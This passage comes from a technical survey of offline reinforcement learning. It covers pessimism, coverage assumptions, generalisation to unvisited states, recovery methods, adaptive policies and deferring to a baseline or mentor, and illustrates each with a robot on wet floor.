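| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 4.68 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 2.1 |

In Miner, the same network scores five times as high as random play or only half as high, depending on how it selects actions. In Fruitbot, a fourth game, taking the most probable action scored higher than sampling. This complicates comparisons between cloning and methods like conservative Q-learning, because a method that learns Q-values normally takes the action with the highest value, while a cloned policy can either sample or take its most probable action. Keshari found that nine of the eleven published Procgen codebases that test on new levels sample actions without an explicit choice at that point in the code.

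The cloning score on Heist is below Keshari's figure for random play. The two studies may have used different game settings, so this only hints that the cloned policy had learned nothing useful for new levels. Keshari's own agents are clearer evidence. After 25 million steps of training on Heist, their return on the training levels was 6.94 (random play gets 3.54), but their return on new levels hadn't improved.

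## When an unvisited state still counts as covered

A table of counts treats every state as unrelated to the others, whereas a neural network generalises from one state to others that look similar. To prove anything about this generalisation, theorists have to assume how states resemble one another. Under such an assumption, an unvisited state can have a small penalty and an informative bound.

### Coverage by direction

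The simplest assumption of this kind is the linear decision process, for which Jin and colleagues give a special version of PEVI. Each state-action pair has a known list of d numbers, its feature vector φ(s, a), whose length is at most 1. The expected reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of those numbers:

r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ and P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′)

Nobody knows the weights θ and μ(s′), but at any given step they are the same for every state and action. One recorded transition is therefore evidence about every pair with similar features. The algorithm estimates Q-values by linear regression on the features and subtracts the penalty

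Γ(s, a) = β · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), where Λ = λI + Σ φφᵀ

The sum runs over the recorded transitions at that step, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant, set to 1, that keeps Λ invertible. Λ grows only in the directions of the recorded feature vectors. For a unit vector φ, φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is roughly one over the number of samples in its direction. In the tabular case, where each state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty is β/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the pair was recorded.

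Suppose the robot's job lasts one step and there are two features, the second of which reflects the water under the moving wheels. The record contains a million uses of "go" on dry floor, all with features (1, 0) and a reward of 1. Jin and colleagues set β to c · dH√ln(2dHK/ξ), where K is the number of episodes, ξ is the allowed chance of error and c is an unspecified constant. With ξ = 5% and c of about 3.5, β is 30. The table gives the penalties for "go" on three floors that are not in the record.

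| Floor | Features of "go" | Estimated reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber matting | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0.018 | 0.58 |
| Damp floor | (0.6, 0.01) | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Wet floor | (0, 1) | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The score is the estimate minus the penalty, with negative results raised to 0 as PEVI requires. A tabular algorithm would have a count of zero for all three floors. Here the matting is effectively covered. If "go" is the best action there, PEVI's bound for an episode that starts on matting is twice the penalty, or 0.036.

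Even a small component in a direction missing from the data can add a lot to the penalty. The damp floor's second feature is only 0.01, but it accounts for nearly all of the 0.30 penalty, and another million samples from dry floor would not reduce its contribution. A hundred samples with the features (0, 1) would reduce the damp floor's penalty to 0.035, but the wet floor's only to 3, which is still three times the largest possible reward.

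Penalties can now differ between two actions that nobody has tried. Suppose the engineers believe that stopping is the same everywhere and give "stop" the features (0.5, 0) on every floor. Its penalty is 0.015 and its score is 0.485. The robot goes when it is on matting and stops when it is on damp or wet floor, though it has never seen any of these surfaces. Under tabular pessimism, its choice on wet floor depended on how the software broke ties.

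The robot stops because stopping resembles the data, but the same rule could send it forward. If the engineers had decided that braking on a damp floor involves more water than rolling across it, and had given "stop" the features (0.5, 0.02) there, its penalty would be 0.6, its score would be 0 and the robot would go. The penalty measures how unfamiliar an action is, and an unfamiliar action may be the safe one. Far from the data, the rule also stops ranking the actions. Any action whose second feature exceeds about a thirtieth of its first scores 0, so if both actions are that unfamiliar, they tie as before.

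The robot can choose correctly on the real wet floor because these features rule out the mirror floor, where stopping on X breaks the robot. If "stop" always has the features (0.5, 0), it must earn 0.5 on wet floor too. The engineers supplied that knowledge when they defined φ.

For longer jobs, the features must also describe what happens next, which limits what they can cover. The next-state probabilities must add up to 1 for every state-action pair, so (1, 0) and (0.6, 0) could not both belong to the same two-feature process, but a mixture could. If (1, 0) stands for going on dry floor and (0, 1) for stopping there, "go" on matting might have the features (0.6, 0.4). The probability of each next state would then be 60% of its probability after going on dry floor plus 40% of its probability after stopping there. With a million recorded uses of "go" and 100,000 of "stop" on dry floor, the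 penalty for "go" on matting would be 0.0014β.

But if a pair's features are a linear combination of recorded pairs' features, its next-state probabilities are the same combination of theirs, so it can't lead to a state that no recorded pair leads to. On wet floor, "go" leads to the broken state and "stop" to the safe end state, and no recorded pair leads to either. Any correct linear features for the ten-step robot must therefore give these two actions on wet floor directions that the record doesn't cover, where the penalty is largest. Linear structure can extend the guarantee to a new surface where actions lead only to states that recorded pairs also lead to, but it can't extend it to the robot's wet floor.

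### A ratio that can be finite when C* is not

Jiang and Xie use the same idea to replace C*. Let Σ_π be the average of φφᵀ over the comparator's occupancy and Σ_D its average over the data distribution. Their coverage parameter for linear classes is at most the largest value of uᵀΣ_πu / uᵀΣ_Du over all directions u. In the one-step job, a comparator that goes on matting has a ratio of 0.36, even though C* is infinite.

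For a guarantee from every start at once, the data therefore have to cover only the directions that the optimal policy uses from each start, and thousands of surfaces may share one direction. A tabular problem would require a fixed fraction of episodes from each starting state.

Jiang and Xie show that an even weaker condition is enough for estimating a policy's return. The data need to cover only the policy's average feature vector. If a policy encounters (0.6, 0.1) half the time and (0.6, −0.1) the other half, the average is (0.6, 0), which the dry-floor data cover, and the errors in the second direction cancel. This makes the estimated average return accurate, but the estimated Q-values may still be badly wrong in both situations. Jiang and Xie point out that accuracy at particular states needs the stronger form of coverage.

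### Realisability and Bellman completeness

Linear features are one way to restrict the form of a Q-function. More generally, an algorithm searches a class of candidate functions, such as the functions a particular neural network can compute. Realisability means that this class contains, at least approximately, the true Q-function of each policy under consideration.

Realisability and enough data are sufficient in ordinary prediction problems but not in reinforcement learning, because the common reinforcement learning algorithms fit each new estimate to targets computed from the previous one. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result showing that this procedure can diverge even with infinite data, exact optimisation and a one-parameter class that contains the true function.

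In a small example, the first of two states leads to the second, the second leads to itself, and there is no reward, so both true values are 0. The function class has one parameter, w, and assigns value w to the first state and 2w to the second, so it contains the true values at w = 0. If fitting starts at w = 1 with a discount factor of 0.9, the target for both states is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the two states appear equally often in the data, the best fit is then w = 1.08. Each further round multiplies w by 1.08, and after a hundred rounds it is about 2,200.

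Bellman completeness rules this out. It requires that, for any function in the class, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state is also in the class. The example violates it because the targets (1.8, 1.8) do not have the form (w, 2w). Enlarging the class can break completeness. Here, the class containing only the zero function is complete, but adding the other functions of the form (w, 2w) makes it incomplete. Jiang and Xie contrast this with ordinary prediction, where a richer class does no harm. In a linear decision process, the class of all functions linear in φ is always complete.

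In 2021, Xie, Cheng and colleagues, in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a pessimistic method on realisability and completeness. They require completeness to hold only on average over the data distribution. Their realisability condition is stricter, because for each policy in the class, some candidate function must fit well under the occupancy of every policy in the class, including policies that visit states outside the data.

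Engineers cannot tell from the data whether their function class is realisable. Suppose every function in the class ranks stopping above going on wet floor. The class may contain the true Q-functions for the real floor, but it cannot contain them all for the mirror floor, which produces identical data. Engineers can check whether the recorded features span every direction of the feature space, and Xie and colleagues recommend this as easier to verify than a finite C*. But that check still assumes that the features are right where there is no data.

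### How much the candidates still disagree

For each policy, the method of Xie and colleagues keeps every candidate Q-function that is consistent with the data, meaning that its values at recorded state-action pairs nearly match the recorded reward plus its own value for the next state. The policy's score is the lowest value that any of these functions gives to the starting state. The method picks the policy with the highest score and does not subtract a penalty from each action.

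Their bound on suboptimality has two parts. The first shrinks with more data, apart from terms for approximation error. The second, the off-support error, covers the comparator's visits to places that the data do not reach:

1/(1 − γ) · Σ max(d^π(s, a) − ν(s, a), 0) · [Δ(s, a) − γ E Δ(s′, π)]

Here ν is any distribution to which accuracy on the data carries over, and the bound uses the most favourable one. Δ is the difference between the surviving function for the comparator that gives the start state the highest value and the one that gives it the lowest. E Δ(s′, π) is the average of this difference at the next state under the comparator. The term can vanish either because the data cover the comparator or because the surviving functions agree wherever the data don't cover it.

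Suppose episodes start on wet floor and never end, γ = 0.9, and the class contains every function with values from 0 to 10. The comparator always stops. One surviving function assigns 10 to both stopping on X and the safe end state, while another assigns 0 to both. Δ is therefore 10 at each step, the expression in square brackets is 1, and the off-support error is 10, the largest possible loss. All policies tie because each has a lowest value of 0.

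With a narrow function class, the surviving functions may instead all give the same values on wet floor, which makes the off-support error zero even though there are still no data from X. The theorem remains valid because it also includes the realisability error, which is large if those shared values are wrong for a state that some policy visits. The method needs this error as an input to set how much inconsistency it allows before discarding a function. Xie and colleagues suggest that model selection might help when the error is unknown, but it would have no data from wet floor to use.

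They also concede that the exact method is impractical because it would have to evaluate policies one by one, so they give a faster version with a weaker bound. Both versions apply pessimism only to the start state's value. If every episode starts on dry floor, these versions also don't determine the action on wet floor unless the policy class restricts it.

### Smoothness between recorded points

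People often assume that a neural network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, which is a weaker assumption than linearity. In *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025) try to use this assumption to set a boundary for safe generalisation. They treat each recorded state-action pair as a point and form the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of those points. They then add a margin around the hull no wider than its diameter.

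Their first result assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which a very wide network changes during training much as a linear model would. If a pair lies at distance z from the nearest recorded pair, the network's Q-values for the two differ by at most

C · (√(mz) + 2z)

where C is a constant and m is the smaller of the two points' distances from the origin. Within the hull and its margin, z is limited, so the difference is too. The limit tightens slowly near the data because of the square root: with m = 1, reducing z from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes it only about twelve times smaller.

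This result limits how much the network's estimate can change inside the convex hull of the data, but not how wrong the estimate can be. Suppose a robot faces a pillar, and the data contains recordings of it steering left and steering right, both with a return of 10. Driving straight ahead is the average of the two, so it lies inside the hull, and the result limits how far the estimate can fall below 10 even though the robot would hit the pillar. For the estimate to be accurate, the true Q-function must also be smooth. Yao and colleagues support this step with a result about the continuity of the network, so the smoothness of the true Q-function remains an extra assumption.

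Their algorithm sets the value of an unfamiliar action to that of a nearby recorded action in the same state. They prove that this moves the estimates closer to the true values if the recorded actions' values are accurate and the true values vary smoothly. They also report better scores than existing methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. But the algorithm needs a recorded state, so it can't help on wet floor, where there are no recorded actions whose values it could use.

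The hull itself includes some unvisited states. If the data contain fully dry and fully wet floor, the hull also includes half-damp floor. If they contain only dry floor, wet floor is covered only if the margin around the hull reaches it. In the first result, Yao and colleagues set the margin's width to the largest distance from any point in the hull to the nearest recorded point. Dense sampling of dry floor therefore gives a narrow margin, and more dry-floor data make it narrower.

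### Symmetry

In some tasks, a transformation such as a rotation turns one situation into another with the same Q-values, which is a stronger structure than smoothness. Weltevrede and colleagues study this in Rotational Reacher, a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow. The shoulder sits somewhere on a circle, and the hand has to reach the centre. The network is trained on four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and tested on positions anywhere on the circle. The same torques work at every position, as long as the arm is rotated to match.

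Weltevrede and colleagues separate the effect of pessimism from the process that produces it. They take a set of pessimistic Q-values for the states that the optimal policy visits in training, and train a network to reproduce them. The level of pessimism, η, is the largest amount by which any of these targets falls below the true Q-value. Their first theorem has several conditions:

- The network is infinitely wide.
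- Every state that the optimal policy meets in a test context is a transformed version of one from training, with the same optimal Q-values.
- The targets are symmetric, meaning that they are the same at all the training positions.
- At every training state, the best action's target exceeds those of the worse actions by at least a certain margin.

The network's greedy policy is then optimal in the test contexts with high probability, however large η is. The proof builds on an earlier result that an infinite ensemble of networks becomes perfectly symmetric if its training data include every transformation. Weltevrede and colleagues bound how far a single network falls short of that symmetry when its training data include only some transformations. The required margin therefore grows with the distance between a test rotation and the nearest training rotation. In the Reacher, this distance is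 at most 45 degrees.

One step in the proof is doubtful. To show that the margin doesn't depend on η, Weltevrede and colleagues replace the size of the pessimistic targets with that of the true values, reasoning that pessimistic targets are lower. But a target of −10 is lower than a true value of 1 and larger in size. Since η can become arbitrarily large only if targets fall far below zero, the step fails in the case the theorem emphasises. A weaker form of the conclusion may still hold. If pessimism lowers only the values of the worse actions, it also widens the gap between them and the best action, so the margin and the gap would grow together.

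The second theorem proves that, for some tasks, certain mildly pessimistic targets that break the symmetry give optimal behaviour in training but fail in testing, while far more pessimistic symmetric targets succeed. In the one-step task used for the proof, the lowered values of the worse actions change in a regular pattern from one training position to the next. The network extends this pattern to the positions in between, until its estimate for a worse action exceeds its estimate for the best one.

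The table gives average returns over 50 training runs on Rotational Reacher, with networks of ordinary width. The largest possible return is about 1.

| Targets | Tested on | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 | η = 1 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Symmetric | New positions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric | Training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
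| Asymmetric | New positions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The comparison at η = 1 is the most informative. Both networks are perfect in training, but one scores 0.99 at new positions and the other 0.68. At η = 10, the asymmetric network fails in training too, so it doesn't meet the second theorem's conditions, and its score of 0.23 is little evidence about generalisation. The symmetric network's result at η = 10 also gives some reassurance about the doubtful step in the first proof, at least for this task.

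Offline datasets are rarely symmetric, because people record some situations more often than others, and penalties based on those counts are uneven in the same way. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore restore the symmetry by data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the recorded observations. They trained a policy on data from a single shoulder position with implicit Q-learning, an offline method that avoids evaluating unrecorded actions. With expert data, the policy scored 0.49 at test positions without augmentation, 0.94 with rotated copies added to the training data, and 0.98 when they also added a loss that makes the policy give the same output for an observation and its rotated copy. With suboptimal data, the three scores were 0.32, 0.61 and 0.85.

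The engineers have to know which symmetries the task has. If they tell the robot that a change of lamps makes no difference, it will treat F′ as F and go. This is correct if F′ is the reading for dry floor under the new lamps, but if F′ is the reading for wet floor, the robot will go there too and break. No true symmetry, such as a rotation, maps wet floor to dry floor, because the best actions on them differ.

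### When only the network connects the states

Most deep offline methods don't state such an assumption explicitly. Conservative Q-learning belongs to a family of methods that, according to Weltevrede and colleagues, aim for Q-values no higher than the true ones for every action in the dataset's states. This aim does not extend to other states. Xie and colleagues write that the theory behind conservative Q-learning is sound in the tabular case, but that its extension to function approximation is only heuristic. In a new state, the Q-values are whatever the network computes from weights learned on other states.

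Pessimism can still affect those values indirectly. Suppose the record covers floors with dampness from 0 to 0.1, and the learner fits a straight line to the Q-values of each action. "Go" has a value of 9.5 at dampness 0 and 9.4 at 0.1, while "stop" has a value of 5 at both. At dampness 1, a fully wet floor, the lines give 8.5 for "go" and 5 for "stop", so the robot goes. If the record contains few uses of "go" near 0.1, a penalty might lower its value there to 9. Its line then falls to 4.5 at dampness 1, and the robot stops. If "stop" is the rare action near 0.1 instead, and the penalty lowers its value there to 4.5, its line falls to 0 at dampness 1 and the robot goes. The robot's action on a wet floor would then depend on which action the operators rarely took on slightly damp floors. Networks don't extrapolate as simply as straight lines do, but the asymmetric targets in the Reacher caused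 the same kind of failure between training positions.

A policy can do worse in new states even when its values at the recorded states are accurate. With η = 0.01, the Reacher's targets were within a hundredth of the true Q-values, and the policy scored 0.98 in training but only 0.76 at new positions. Stronger symmetric pessimism made the values less accurate but raised the score at new positions to 0.99, presumably because it separated the best action more clearly from the rest.

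In 2024, Park et al. argued that researchers were paying too much attention to value estimates. They separately studied how well offline methods learn values, how the methods turn those values into a policy, and how that policy behaves when deployed. They traced much of the methods' poor performance to states outside the data. They proposed using data that covers more states and adjusting the policy while it runs.

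Later results partly support this. Weltevrede and colleagues found that applying augmentation to the policy alone worked at least as well as applying it to the value function or to both. RAD, the planner from the maze tests, also intervenes at test time, by steering towards recorded states. Yao and colleagues still aim for better value estimates, though for unfamiliar actions in recorded states. Weltevrede and colleagues note that Park et al. studied the edge of the data in a single environment, while their own tests involve new contexts. Those tests used one simulated arm and two learning algorithms. It is still unclear whether transformations that are not true symmetries of a task, such as random distortions of a camera image, would help in the same way.

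## Theories that prescribe an action in uncovered states

Engineers who have no good reason to think that wet floor resembles dry floor can still give the robot a rule for unfamiliar places. The robot can try to get back to familiar ones, act and learn from the result, or let someone else decide. Each rule can break the tie on X, where ordinary pessimism gives both actions the same worst-case value, but each relies on something that isn't in the dataset.

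### Steering back to familiar states

Most offline algorithms never train the policy at states outside the data. Recovery methods do. They add a little random noise to a recorded state s to get a nearby state ŝ, and train the policy to move from ŝ to a state that followed s in the data.

In 2023, Jiang, Yao and Tan, in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method of this kind called OSR. It first learns an inverse dynamics model, I(a | s, s′), which estimates the probability that action a was the one that took the agent from s to s′. It then adds a term to conservative Q-learning that pulls the policy towards this model's answers:

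minimise over π: KL( average of I(a | ŝ, s′) over s′ ‖ π(a | ŝ) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the average runs over the states s′ that follow s under the behaviour policy.

Some of the inverse model's training labels may be wrong, depending on what the added noise represents. Suppose a robot at position 5 moved forward by 1 and reached position 6. OSR also trains the model on a noisy copy of this transition, from 5.2 to 6, still labelled with a move of 1. That label is right if the robot was really at 5 and its sensor was slightly off, but if the robot was really at 5.2, the correct move is 0.8.

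Jiang and colleagues claim that minimising the term above gives the same policy as minimising KL(P(s′ | s, π_β) ‖ P(s′ | ŝ, π)), where π_β is the behaviour policy. That policy would produce the same next states from ŝ as the behaviour policy produced from s. They assume that the learned policy gives every action some minimum probability, and that the behaviour policy's next-state probabilities vary continuously with the state and are positive for every pair of states.

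The last assumption, that the behaviour policy can reach every state from every other in a single step, excludes the wet floor, because the robot's behaviour policy never leaves F. If the assumption held, the data distribution would cover every state, and X would at worst be missing from the sample.

Even where the assumptions hold, the result is less ambitious than it looks. By Bayes' rule, I(a | ŝ, s′) equals π_β(a | ŝ) · P(s′ | ŝ, a) / P(s′ | ŝ, π_β). Substituting this into the average gives

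π_β(a | ŝ) · Σ P(s′ | ŝ, a) · [P(s′ | s, π_β) / P(s′ | ŝ, π_β)]

where the sum runs over s′. By continuity, the ratio in square brackets lies between 1 − δ and 1 + δ for some small δ, so the whole expression is within the same factor of π_β(a | ŝ). With an exact inverse model, OSR therefore trains the agent to do roughly what the behaviour policy would have done at ŝ. That is sensible if the operators were competent, but on wet floor nobody recorded what they would have done.

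Mao and colleagues use a forward model instead. Their method, SCAS, learns M, which predicts the next state from a state and an action, and favours next states with high value:

maximise over π: average of exp(α[V(s′) − V(s)]) · log M(s′ | ŝ, π(ŝ))

V is the estimated value, and α sets how strongly the method prefers valuable states. With α = 0, every recorded next state counts equally, which would steer the agent back to bad states as readily as to good ones. From position 5.2, an accurate forward model would lead the policy to move by 0.8. Mao and colleagues also prove two propositions with the noise set to zero. These show that, at states in the data, the best policy under this objective uses only actions that the behaviour policy takes there. The evidence that the agent recovers from states outside the data is experimental.

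Jiang and colleagues tested recovery by making simulated robots take 5, 10 or 20 random actions, as if something had knocked them. The table compares scores on the random-to-expert scale in the usual test and after 20 random actions. State deviation correction is an earlier recovery method that learns a forward model.

| Task | Conservative Q-learning | State deviation correction | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|
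| Running | 62.4 → 42.1 | 101.3 → 83.3 | 94.7 → 91.7 |
| Walking | 98.7 → 52.0 | 105.3 → 95.6 | 114.3 → 110.1 |
| Hopping | 111.0 → 54.4 | 112.9 → 89.2 | 113.1 → 106.1 |

OSR lost between 3% and 6%, while conservative Q-learning lost a third to a half. Mao and colleagues ran a similar test, adding noise to the robots' actions. SCAS scored higher than conservative Q-learning and state deviation correction at every noise level.

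The ordinary scores of these methods are less settled. On a hopping task with data from an agent's practice, Jiang and colleagues report 96.7 for OSR and 48.6 for conservative Q-learning, while Mao and colleagues report 42.1 for OSR and 88.7 for conservative Q-learning. Differences in implementation may explain much of this reversal, since Jiang and colleagues took some of their comparison scores from other papers, and Mao and colleagues list OSR as a method that needs tuning for each dataset.

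A knocked robot is a favourable case for recovery. Its legs obey the same equations of motion whether or not its current pose is in the data, and a small knock leaves it close to recorded poses. A model fitted to those poses therefore has a good chance of being right just outside them. Mao and colleagues add that their method predicts only one step ahead, which limits how far errors can grow. On a wet floor, the model is less likely to be right because the friction that affects the robot's movement has changed.

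Suppose we describe floors by dampness and train with enough noise to reach a fully wet floor. OSR would label those invented wet floors with the actions that operators took on dry floor, which were "go" ten times out of eleven, so the robot would mostly go and break. SCAS would use its forward model to predict where "go" and "stop" lead from wet floor. In the record, both actions always end on dry floor, so the model would probably predict that both lead back to F, and the choice would depend on the estimated Q-values.

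A perfect forward model wouldn't help either. From X, both actions lead to states outside the data, and the recovery term rewards only a return to recorded states, so it would favor neither. If the robot had a reverse gear that took it back to dry floor, the recovery term would favor using it, given an accurate model. But the data would look the same if reversing on wet floor broke the robot, so trusting the model requires assuming that reversing works the same way on wet and dry floor.

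*Beyond Non-Expert Demonstrations* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to familiar states. Under its method, ODAF, a policy is acceptable if, from every state in the dataset, it leads only to states that the behaviour policy visits, even if it takes actions the behaviour policy never took. For example, an untried reverse gear on dry floor would be acceptable if it kept the robot on dry floor.

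ODAF estimates the probability of leaving the data's states using a learned dynamics model and an uncertainty measure U, which is the disagreement among several Q-networks at the predicted next state. If U is at least some positive number U_min at every unseen state-action pair, the probability is at most the average U of the next state divided by U_min. For example, if U_min is 0.5 and the average is 0.05, the probability is at most 10%. The bound is only as reliable as the dynamics model, which has to predict the results of actions that nobody has tried.

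A second theorem in the same paper bounds the error in ODAF's Q-values, but no policy can meet one of its conditions. The condition requires the probability of every possible next state to be smaller than that state's share of the data by at least a fixed factor, yet the probabilities and the shares both add up to 1. The bound may hold without the condition, which only shrinks a term that repeated updates remove anyway. However, the main term is inversely proportional to the square root of the expected number of samples of each state-action pair, so it is infinite on wet floor. The test for acceptable policies covers only states in the dataset, so it doesn't determine what a robot that starts on X should do.

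### Learning during the episode

So far, the robot's policy has been a fixed rule from states to actions. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, argue that a policy should also react to what happens while it runs. They begin with a prior, which gives a probability to each environment the agent might be in, and update it with the dataset to get a posterior. The objective is the policy's average return over the posterior:

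J(π) = average of J_M(π) over environments M, weighted by P(M | dataset)

The agent is then effectively in one of these environments without knowing which. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic partially observable decision process, because the hidden part is a fact about the environment that the agent hasn't learned. They prove that the best policy needs only the current state and the current belief, meaning how much the episode so far has raised or lowered the probability of each environment.

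To show how poorly a fixed rule can perform, Ghosh and colleagues construct a corridor with positions from −n to n. The agent starts in the middle and receives a reward of −1 per step until it finds the exit, which is at one end. No recorded trajectory reached either end, so the exit is equally likely to be at either one. An agent with memory can walk to one end and turn back if the exit isn't there, which takes n or 3n steps, for an average of 2n. An agent without memory can't tell whether it is on its way out or back. If it always heads right, it never finds an exit on the left, so it has to move at random. They prove that it needs at least n²/2 steps on average. For n = 100, that is at least 5,000 steps, against 200 for the agent with memory.

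Let w be the prior probability that the wet floor is the real one, where stopping is safe, and 1 − w the probability that it is the mirror floor, where going is safe. Any dry-floor dataset is as likely on one floor as on the other, so the posterior equals the prior, however long the record is. At step 1 on X, stopping is worth 5w on average and going is worth 5(1 − w), so the robot stops if w is above one half.

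The robot's memory doesn't help here because its first action determines the outcome. If it breaks, it learns which floor it was on too late to use that information. Adaptation could help if the robot could identify the floor before committing. Suppose it can test the surface with one wheel. The test earns no reward for that step, leaves the robot on X and shows which floor it is on.

| Plan on X | Return on real floor | Return on mirror floor | Average if w = 0.5 | Average if w = 0.95 |
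|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| go | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| test, then act | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Testing is best when w is between 0.1 and 0.9. Outside that range, the robot is confident enough to skip the test. At w = 0.95 it stops at once, and if it is on the mirror floor, it breaks. The Bayesian objective makes the robot's choice best on average over the prior, but does not guarantee good performance in an environment to which the prior gives low probability.

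Testing also shows that a cautious agent can benefit from memory. If we judge each plan by its worse return on the two floors, stopping and going both score 0, while testing scores 4.5. But this advantage depends on knowing that the test is safe on wet floor. If we judge the plans by their worst return over every environment consistent with the data, including ones in which the test breaks the robot, all three score 0.

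Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) study a more forgiving problem in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, a bandit with two arms and 100 pulls. The first arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the dataset contains only that arm. They train several reward models on the data and treat each as a possible version of the bandit. The models' predictions differ about ten times as much for the second arm as for the first. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent never pulls the second arm. Without the penalty, it learns to try the second arm briefly and then keep pulling whichever arm is better.

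A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose the second arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1, each equally likely, and the agent tries it ten times. If the arm is good, the agent keeps pulling it and earns about 90. If it is bad, the agent earns about 1 from the trials and 45 from pulling the first arm for the remaining 90 pulls. The average is 68, against 50 for always pulling the first arm. Trying the second arm loses about 4 if it is bad and gains about 40 if it is good. With only one pull, both arms have an expected reward of 0.5, so trying the second has no advantage. The robot on wet floor is close to this single-pull case.

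In such an ensemble, the models' disagreement about an arm with no data presumably comes mostly from their different random starting weights. If so, the prior for that arm comes from those weights and the network's design, rather than from anyone's judgment of what is reasonable to believe about it.

Ni and colleagues also built a practical algorithm, NEUBAY, which trains a policy with memory inside learned models of the environment. On 33 benchmark datasets, it performed about as well as the leading conservative methods, and it set new best scores on seven. NEUBAY stops each simulated episode when the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold, to keep errors from accumulating. This makes training more reliable, but the policy trains little in the states where the predictions differ most, which probably include the wet floor.

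Experiments by Ghosh and colleagues suggest that adaptation helps when an agent can recover from a wrong guess. In one experiment, the agent must leave a room through the only unlocked door of four, and a photograph indicates which door that is. An agent that misidentifies the door finds it locked and can try another. Adaptive policies did best, and often succeeded even when only one of the five value networks identified the right door. A conservative policy sometimes never tried any door, because at least one network assigned a low value to each direction, while all five assigned an acceptable value to standing still.

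The gains were smaller in mazes. After training on 200 mazes, the adaptive agent solved 31% of new ones, and a conservative agent solved 23%. After 1,000 mazes, they solved 79% and 75%, a gap about as large as the reported uncertainty. On standard robot benchmarks, Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement relatively minor. In all these tasks, a wrong move usually wastes time but breaks nothing. Ghosh and colleagues also don't expect adaptation to help everywhere. For example, if an agent learns to drive through a city from data that contain no small roads, they expect it to do no better than a conservative agent that keeps to the main roads.

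In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that if an agent will go on interacting with the world, offline training should prepare it to keep learning, with the posterior after the dataset serving as the prior for later learning. They suggest that large models trained on broad data about how things move could supply a better initial prior. For the robot, such a model might have learned elsewhere that wheels slip on water, which would push w towards 1. The robot would then stop because, like a person, it would expect to slip.

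The paper also proposes judging agents over several episodes with a shared memory. In the wet-floor problem, if 50 robots start on wet floor one after another, the first can try "stop", and if it breaks, the other 49 will "go". The company loses at most one robot. But it learns which action is safe by risking that robot, so the knowledge comes from new data on X. The paper acknowledges that guarantees for policies that find good unseen actions this way remain largely an open problem.

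### Handing the decision to a baseline or a mentor

A more modest approach is to follow an existing policy wherever the data are thin. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) presents a method for this, called SPIBB. If a state-action pair appears in the data fewer times than a chosen minimum, the learned policy gives that action the same probability as the baseline policy does. It can improve on the baseline only by redistributing probability among the actions that meet the minimum. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned policy earns nearly as much reward as the baseline, with a margin of error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the minimum count.

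This guarantee is informative on wet floor. All counts for wet floor, the broken state and the safe end state are zero, so the learned robot does exactly what the baseline would do and earns the same reward. This holds even if C* is infinite, because the guarantee compares the learned policy with the baseline, not with the best policy.

But the baseline may never have been run on wet floor either. Suppose it is a simple program that goes ten times out of eleven, whatever the surface. It works well enough on dry floor, but on X it breaks the robot 91% of the time and earns 0.45 on average, where the best policy earns 5. The learned robot does the same there. If the baseline is the behaviour of past operators rather than a program, the engineers have to estimate it from the record, which contains no data on X.

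A defender of the method could argue that the learned robot makes nothing worse because the company was going to use the baseline anyway. That is fair if the company would have sent the old robots onto the same wet floors, but the comparison no longer holds if it sends the new robots to more places because they perform better.

A mentor who can look at the floor is a stronger resource. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent may hand a decision to a mentor who could do much better than the agent's own worst case. Besides their first guarantee, about unprecedented events, they prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring goes to zero. On wet floor, breaking and stopping safely would both be new to the agent. If the first guarantee covers both events, the agent can reliably avoid causing either only by letting the mentor act, and once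 the mentor has stopped there, stopping is no longer unprecedented.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how often a learner needs to ask a mentor for help. In each round, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner aims to maximise the product of the payoffs because a single catastrophe is final. A learner with a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 100 rounds.

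They first prove that, without further assumptions, any learner must either ask the mentor for help in a constant fraction of rounds or face near-certain catastrophe. Their second result assumes that what is safe for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one, and that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a learner could master in an ordinary online problem, where mistakes can be undone. Under these assumptions, both the rate of asking and the loss relative to the mentor approach zero as the number of rounds grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), a follow-up with Liévano-Karim, extends the second result to general Markov decision processes, including ones with irreversible steps.

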